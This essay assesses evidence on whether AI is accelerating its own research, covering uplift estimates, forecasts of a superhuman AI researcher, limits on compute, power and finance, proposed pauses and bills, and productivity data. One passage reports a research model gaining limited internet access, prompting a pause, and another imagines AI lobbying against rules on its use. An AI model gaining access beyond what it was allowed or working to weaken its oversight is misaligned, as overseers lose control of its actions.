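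People also seem to report larger gains when asked about speed than about value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they aren't worth much.

Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other research work substitute for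 each other somewhat more or less easily than he assumes.

Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 after considering reasons to go lower. One is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to roughly two. Researchers may also write a lot of code that adds little, such as elaborate charts they wouldn't have made by hand. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that agents greatly increased the code developers produced but not the software their companies shipped.

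With Greenblatt's weight for labour, an uplift of 2.8 makes software research about 1.8 times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress, the total pace rises by around 40%. This figure is plausible for spring 2026 and close to METR's lower estimate for the year.

Going from Kwa's 2.5 in the second quarter to Cotra's ten in October would take a fourfold rise in about five months. Self-reports at Anthropic did rise threefold, from a median of 4 in March to an average of 12. But Kwa's estimate leaves out help with reading, planning or analysis, while Cotra's covers everything that speeds researchers up, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things. On the public evidence, an uplift between three and eight seems more likely than ten, though it could be well below or above that range.

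### A forecast that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they judged to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. As recently as August, they had judged overall progress to be behind that scenario.

They then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole research staff, would arrive:

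| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
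| Extending staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both. If Anthropic has progressed only 1.3 times as fast as before, which wouldn't have surprised METR, most of the dates would move later.

The earliest date comes from the most fragile method. The group kept only simulated futures that match the new estimate, which had less than a 4% chance of occurring even under its most aggressive settings. In most of those futures, AI took over research unusually quickly, so it's no surprise that it continues to do so. When the group also required the futures to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

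A person who starts at 4% needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't to reach even odds. METR's report, with most of its evidence blacked out, probably isn't that strong by itself. Lifland and colleagues could reply that their model was too conservative, and they list several ways it may have been wrong. They also published within a week of METR's report and warned of possible errors. Their forecast reasonably describes what would follow if METR's central guess is right and the acceleration compounds, but as an overall forecast it seems to leave too little room for that guess to be wrong.

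Still, some people who hadn't always expected an explosion also revised their views. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

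### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

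This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because DeepMind has comparable researchers, at least as many chips as most rivals and strong models of its own. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. Suppose AI triples the code that researchers produce. Kwa's method would then give an uplift of 1.7, software research about 1.35 times as fast, and overall progress 18% faster if software supplies half of it. METR got an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic from the index, so the index could easily miss an 18% change.

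Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work behind each new model without raising the overall pace, because the work has also become harder. Or DeepMind's pace may have changed in the autumn. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements, but it described a period in which Anthropic may have been using better models internally than DeepMind was.

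If both companies have measured themselves correctly, AI may speed up research only once it passes a certain level, or only in a company organised to use it well. Alternatively, the underlying change may be equally small everywhere but look large at Anthropic because its earlier period was slow. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and its definition doesn't include a success rate. Its November study found that agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour jobs without help, so the intern evidently needs a good deal of supervision.

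OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up by less than these figures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date for a more ambitious target, an AI that could replace the researchers altogether. However, OpenAI first set its schedule in 2025 and may now expect to beat it.

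### Telling compounding from a one-time gain

Another year of index scores would help distinguish a one-time uplift from compounding, but may not settle the question. In the earlier example of a one-time tenfold uplift, software improves about twice as fast as before in the first year and 1.3 times as fast in the second. Improvement at least twice as fast as before in the second year would favour compounding, but METR's interval for Anthropic was wide enough that the two cases could be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes each new model's score less certain.

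A company could measure software efficiency more cleanly by training a small model every few months with its latest methods and the same amount of compute, then recording the prediction error. This would exclude the effect of larger training runs and avoid relying on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. The test would miss improvements that work only at large scale, so the company would need to repeat it occasionally with a bigger model.

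Uplift also needs to be measured repeatedly. METR's pilot with two Claude models could become a series in which each new internal model is compared with the same older one on research tasks that include choosing what to try. If AI is driving a compounding acceleration, researchers' uplift has to keep rising. If uplift levels off while the index keeps rising fast, either something else is responsible, possibly hiring, or ideas aren't getting much harder to find. The records would therefore have to include headcount as well.

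Data on how researchers spend the time AI saves them would also help. Longer queues for chips, or more experiments for each useful discovery, would be early signs that the feedback loop is reaching its limits. Company records of spending on each kind of training would show whether the one-time gains from scaling up reinforcement learning are running out, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, and whether gains from AI-assisted research are replacing them.

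The most direct test would be to make some research teams use six-month-old models while others use the latest ones, then compare what they discover over a few months. Companies have an obvious reason not to do this, because it would slow down some of their best people. They could disrupt research less by giving teams a new model a few weeks apart, in random order, but a few weeks may be too short for differences in research to show.

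Anthropic already has many of the other figures, including estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw but could not publish. An outside evaluator could report how these figures change from quarter to quarter without describing the methods behind them. Competitors would learn something even from a ratio alone, but people outside the company could see whether the acceleration was growing or fading.

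## How long can the inputs to progress keep growing?

Until AI can do most AI research by itself, progress depends on chips, electricity, data and skilled people, all of which companies have to pay for. Spending on them has grown far faster than the economy, which can't continue for long. This is why some people expect the years until about 2030 to be unusually informative. Either very capable systems arrive while the inputs are still growing fast, or that growth slows and progress from these sources slows too.

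Todd made this argument in March 2025 and gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his estimate varied from day to day between 30% and 80%. He thought companies could keep scaling until 2028 and would run into shortages of money, power, chips and researchers between 2028 and 2032. In his view, a breakthrough is most likely while the effort to find one is growing fastest, so if it hasn't come before that growth slows, the chance in each later year will be lower.

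### Training runs and the supply of chips

The compute used to train leading LLMs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. Training time will probably be the first of these to stop growing. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Longer runs than that don't make economic sense, since a company that started later could use better chips and methods. If runs stop lengthening, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips even faster than they do now.

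Chip supply is growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute can outgrow the world's supply of chips only while the leading developers take a growing share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies' compute grew at OpenAI's pace, a 20% share would become 80% in about five years. The world's stock can't keep tripling, however, if sales of new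 compute grow only 2.5-fold a year. If the stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028, and could then expand little faster than chip production.

Data centres may show the slowdown earlier. The computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is now the largest, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, the largest would have the equivalent of 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2, should have only 3.7 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any larger site due by that date would probably have to be under construction already. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, though, because developers can also spread one training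 run over several sites.

### Electric power

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's share was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double digits", which would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year from 2025 if the figure is 12 gigawatts.

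Three more years at that rate would take OpenAI to nearly 190 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts in 2030, so OpenAI alone would need more than the projected total. More efficient chips help only somewhat, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electricity use tripled.

### Who is paying

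Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for the full year at $720 to 740 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Todd hadn't expected spending to grow this fast. In 2025 he described a scaling step costing hundreds of billions of dollars as comparable in scale to the Apollo programme and larger than the annual profits of the biggest technology companies. Four companies now spend that much in a year, though on many sites and for many customers rather than on one training cluster.

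They can't pay for much more of this out of their own cash flow. Across those four companies and Oracle, capital spending has grown about 70% a year and cash from operations 23%, according to Epoch AI. On those trends, their combined capital spending will exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already does, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

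After that point, companies have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Investors have been willing to fund them so far. By June 2026, the five companies had raised $255 billion that year, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) ("Google plunges, Amazon bleeds cash, Microsoft issues bonds") describes cloud companies with sold-out capacity and orders into 2028, even as their free cash flow turns negative. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief told investors in April to expect a significant increase in capital spending in 2027.

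Observers disagree about whether money or chips will run short first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies lack Google's or Microsoft's profits, so both views could be right about different firms.

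A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. With spending growing 70% a year, new compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales. If companies could increase spending only as fast as their cash grows, 23% a year, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, new compute would still grow by about half each year.

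### When a growing cost meets a budget

A cost C that multiplies by g every year reaches a limit B after ln(B/C) / ln(g) years. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at fourfold a year. At that rate, spending would grow 25-fold to $1 trillion in ln(25) / ln(4), or about 2.3, years, which means December 2028.

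| Annual growth in spending | Reaches $220 billion | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | November 2027 | December 2028 | August 2030 |
| 3-fold | March 2028 | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 2-fold | January 2029 | April 2031 | August 2034 |

The first limit is what Amazon plans to spend on all capital projects in 2026. The second is about what the whole world will spend on AI infrastructure this year, at an annual rate, and $10 trillion is nearly a tenth of world output. If spending quadruples each year, a limit ten times as high allows only 20 more months of growth, so the argument depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact limit. If spending only doubles each year, it could keep growing well into the 2030s.

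Anthropic doesn't really have a fixed compute budget, because much of its compute serves paying customers. Its annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, by Todd's figures, so sales more than covered compute. If revenue also grew fourfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around September 2028. Companies could then keep scaling past 2030, but only because AI revenue had itself become large enough to change the economy. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion from the supply side, arguing that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double each year from about $1 trillion.

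### Data that models make for themselves

Developers have been using up the stock of good human writing. Longterm Wiki reports Epoch AI's estimates that the stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

Models can produce unlimited text, but a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and may get worse. Developers can avoid this by adding information at each round. They let the model use extra compute on a problem, for example by trying many answers, and keep the answers that pass a check. They then train the next model to produce such answers directly. That model can solve somewhat harder problems, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar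 way, by playing against itself.

Todd argued in 2025 that this made the shortage of text much less important, and he seems to have been right. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial problems, have begun to use as much compute as pre-training, or more. AI's results in mathematics during 2026 would be hard to explain if models were limited to what people had already written.

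But the cycle needs a way to check results, so it is limited by a shortage of reliable checks rather than a shortage of text. When the check is a laboratory experiment, it takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires. A limit on human text may therefore still slow progress in the kinds of work where models were already weakest.

### Better algorithms and more researchers

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year over the past decade, and perhaps sixfold recently, according to Genewein and colleagues. This matters for the argument about 2030 because algorithmic progress doesn't need a trillion-dollar budget, though it does need researchers and experiments. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000.

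Other fields have needed more and more people to keep up the same pace. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that if AI could do the research, a company would need just over a year of growth in effective compute to run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost. Whether this would sustain progress depends on how far AI can replace human researchers without running short of compute for experiments.

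Because effective compute includes gains from algorithms, it can show how much a slowdown in spending would delay things. The table gives the time for a 1,000-fold gain, if chips keep improving by 49% a year per dollar:

| Growth in spending on chips | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 3-fold a year | 7.6-fold a year | 3.4 years |
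| 23% a year | 3-fold a year | 5.5-fold a year | 4.1 years |
| None | 3-fold a year | 4.5-fold a year | 4.6 years |
| None | 1.5-fold a year | 2.2-fold a year | 8.6 years |

If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, a complete freeze in spending would add only about 14 months to the wait. The wait would be long if algorithmic progress slowed too, which is likely to some degree because researchers test new methods on the same chips.

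Todd considered what would happen if growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency fell from threefold to 50% a year. He estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take more than 14 years, instead of two and a half. That figure fits 50% growth in the two combined. If each grew by 50%, the leap would take about seven years. The difference matters for anyone who treats 2030 as a deadline, because if the leap took seven years, there would still be a good chance of very capable AI in the 2030s.

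Slower growth in inputs would not show that LLMs had reached their limit either. Researchers would have to compare the gain in capability from each tenfold increase in effective compute before and after the slowdown. If the gains had not shrunk, the method would still be working but would have become too expensive to scale quickly. Costs would also keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year even without growing investment. At a fourfold annual decline, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

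Growth in different inputs will probably slow at different times, and some inputs may partly replace others, so the choice between a breakthrough by 2030 and a slowdown after it is too simple. Spending has risen much faster than Todd expected, but the period he named still looks about right, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers will run out of room to grow within it.

### If investors lose confidence

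Growth in inputs could also stop for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Carlini's example was the American space programme, which lost its funding even though its rockets still worked.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. In late October the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, had its steepest one-day fall since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). On 5 November the index dropped another 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

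Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall in tech stocks to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was that models had stopped improving. That month, VentureBeat reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

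Investors' behaviour still carries some information. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more useful inputs to forecasts because investors are making informed bets with their own money. Two bad months for share prices are not evidence about AI's usefulness, but it would be evidence if investors looked closely at what customers pay for AI and then withdrew for several years.

A loss of funding would also take time to affect the models. Companies have already paid for much of the capacity due in 2027, and large sites take about two years to build, so a funding collapse now would have its main effect from late 2028. Todd and Epoch AI expect growth to slow around then anyway, so it might be hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the collapse.

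### If people decide to slow down

OpenAI has already paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks, about a quarter of the time METR's time horizon now takes to double. Data centre construction can also continue during a short pause in training, so a company can make up some of the lost time afterwards.

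On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he's right, it would restrain pre-training while capabilities kept growing through reinforcement learning.

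Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do so without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means the second half of 2028 even if Congress passed it in early 2027. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

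Genewein and colleagues doubt that limits will hold without international agreement, because countries and companies fear falling behind and development could move to places with weaker rules. They also think a large, visible accident could change public opinion enough to make further scaling politically impossible, even if companies could still afford it.

Deliberate limits would affect the evidence of progress as well as its pace. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, a developer could keep improving models it wasn't allowed to release, and public test scores would level off while capabilities inside the company kept rising. A cap on training would produce a real plateau, but nobody could tell from it how far LLMs could have gone.

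## When would economic data show a transformation?

AI companies can choose how much outsiders see of their models and research, but they don't control national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured output and hours long before LLMs existed. If output per hour grew 10% a year for several years, sceptics and enthusiasts would agree that something had transformed the economy. But this evidence would come late, because firms have to buy AI, learn to use it and change how they work before output per hour rises, and statisticians keep revising their estimates afterwards.

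In late 2026, US productivity is growing at close to its average rate since 1947. People disagree about what to conclude from that.

### Electricity and the forty-year wait

Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one huge engine, through drive belts that all turned at the same speed, so builders stacked the floors around the engine. Owners who switched to electricity but kept this layout gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training.

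The economic historian Paul David presented this history to economists in 1990, when computers were spreading fast and productivity was growing slowly. His *Computer and Dynamo* explicitly compares the two machines as "general purpose engines". By his account, electric power did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

One case isn't enough to predict how long AI will take. Electrifying a factory often meant putting up a new building, while most office workers already have the computer they would use to run an agent. But much of the delay came from working out how to organise an electric factory, which took experiments across many industries, and AI may need similar experiments. David later defended comparing electrification with computerisation against sceptics who thought the two had little in common.

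### Spending that first hides the gains

Reorganising also distorts the productivity figures. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and rewriting its procedures is investing, but national accounts record little of this as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used a model to show that official figures can therefore understate productivity growth in a new technology's early years and overstate it later, when firms collect the benefits.

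Take an economy of 100 workers who each produce one unit a year and would otherwise never become more productive. Some of them stop producing for a while to reorganise the work. Each year that one worker spends on this raises everyone's output by 0.01 units, starting the following year. Statisticians count only the units produced:

| Year | Workers reorganising | Output counted | Growth counted | Growth if reorganising counted as investment |
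|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 96.0 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 97.8 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 103.4 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 111.4 | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 117.6 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 0 | 122.0 | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The last column values the work of reorganising at what the workers doing it would otherwise have produced. In year 2, counted output is still lower than before the reorganising began, although each of the other workers already produces 4% more.

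In this example, counted output equals true output multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the share of work that goes into reorganising. Official growth is therefore too low while s rises, correct while s is steady, and too high while s falls. This limits how much growth a J-curve can hide. To hide an extra half a percentage point of growth a year for three years, s has to rise by about 1.5 points, which is plausible. To hide an extra three points a year over the same period, s has to rise by nearly nine points, and it's hard to believe that firms could shift that much work into reorganising without anyone noticing.

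When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap built up over 30 years, official figures understated productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year.

### AI as a normal technology

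Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread much as electricity did, with its transformative effects taking decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't imply small effects. They distinguish four stages: inventing better models, developing products, deciding to use a product and spreading its use through society. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in models would not suddenly transform the economy.

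The limits are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed to work well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

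Learning from the real world is also slow. AlphaZero's self-play took only hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand their road trials faster. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect each industry, and sometimes each firm, to go through its own learning process.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count users but don't account for how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That was enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9%.

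The essay dates from 2025, before coding agents became widely useful, and its doubts about agents' reliability have held up less well than its account of institutions. *The real AI deploys itself*, a blog post, raises a stronger objection, that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of installing itself. Firms could already overcome many obstacles by hiring enough experts, but they are scarce. AI as good as the best scientists, consultants and salespeople would end the shortage. It could learn a job by shadowing employees, draw up a plan for each firm and help its makers lobby against rules that limited its use. Firms that resisted adopting it would fall behind their competitors.

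The post defines "real AI" as AI that can do all this, and accepts that obstacles will matter for weaker systems. So the two sides disagree less about 2026 than about the years after such AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the diffusion crux. Extra expertise removes some obstacles much better than others. A thousand brilliant consultants might redesign a hospital's paperwork in a month, but they couldn't find out in that time whether a drug is safe after two years of use, or waive a law that requires a doctor's signature.

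A commenter on the post described an intermediate case that seems more likely in the next few years. AI still takes a lot of work to integrate, but it is so cheap and fast at many tasks that large companies and new ones integrate it anyway. The businesses that don't are mostly small and old.

*The Twilight of the Chatbots* describes a study of OpenAI's staff in which legal, HR and other non-technical departments adopted agents at nearly the same rate as coders. A quarter of employees had at least four agents running at once every week. This is close to a best case for adoption, because OpenAI's lawyers can get help from the people who built the agents. But if ordinary firms reached the same level in three years, the normal-technology view would become hard to defend well before productivity figures could settle the matter.

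### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for advance signs of a much larger change, a singularity, which he defines as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. Whether it happens depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. If it is above 1, production shifts towards computers, which help to produce more computers, and growth keeps rising.

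Nordhaus uses the example of pilots to explain why full automation differs from partial automation. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and going from one to none raises it without limit. Similar arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Suppose AI does a share x of all tasks at negligible cost, people move to the remaining tasks, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Output per hour worked then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − x). Automating the first 10% of tasks over five years adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth, while going from 80% to 90% over five years adds about 15. If automation proceeded steadily, growth figures would therefore look unimpressive until quite late.

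Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether a singularity was approaching, and applied them to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Series | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Exceed 1 | Too close to 1 to tell |
| Productivity growth | Rise | No rise |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 |
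| Capital relative to output | Rise ever faster | Slowly falling |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rise, if official figures are missing gains from better computers | No broad rise |

He also found that, across 89 kinds of goods and services, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. Spending therefore shifts towards whatever improves slowly. This effect, named after the economist William Baumol, lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

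Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. He extended the trend in capital's share and got a date of about 2100, plus or minus 20 years.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the remaining 47.3% as capital's share. In his simulation, faster growth becomes obvious once that share passes 80%. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, so a decade of further data has hardly changed his projected date.

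A straight-line projection, though, gives poor warning of a process that might suddenly speed up. Nordhaus's simulation assumes that information capital improves by 10% a year and that the elasticity is 1.25. With that elasticity, effective capital per worker must grow roughly 1,800-fold to raise capital's share from 47% to 80%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI has lately grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, 1,800-fold growth would take little more than three years if AI were the only form of capital. Such a rapid change isn't imminent because AI is a small part of the capital stock, which also includes buildings, vehicles and machinery, but the date of 2100 depends on AI remaining a small part.

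A falling labour share wouldn't necessarily mean falling pay. In the simulation, wages grow faster and faster even as nearly all income goes to capital, because total output grows so quickly.

### Productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. But one quarter's figure is weak evidence. The first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 1.3 points lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it on 8 December, mainly because it had underestimated output. The increase over a full year is steadier, and the Bureau revised it only from 2.1% to 2.4%.

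Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. That is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but the period began three years before ChatGPT was released, and the growth looks more like a return to normal than a transformation.

AI could still have contributed to productivity growth. By Todd's figures, AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it saves a quarter of the time on those tasks, the ratio implied by Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, productivity was about 1.4% higher than it would have been without AI, which adds about half a percentage point to annual growth over three years. This is consistent with Levanon's view in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* (2026) that strong productivity growth is partly due to AI. If AI helps with 12% of tasks by 2027, as Todd forecasts, productivity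 would rise by another 1.6% on the same assumption.

Productivity growth varied widely around the average. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year, while productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% and their profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. The corporate gains might be an early sign of firms using AI well, but they might also come from the boom in building AI. Companies that design chips or rent out computing power are nonfinancial corporations, and they can sell far more without hiring many more people. Separate figures for firms that sell AI and firms that only use it would help distinguish these explanations.

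### The missing white-collar jobs

The best-known early study of AI and jobs found almost no effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. But the economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours up to 2024 in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The result is convincing for the chatbots of that period, though it can't show much about agents.

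Later American research suggests that AI affects pay before employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of Claude use. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations with the highest use, and no detectable effect on employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

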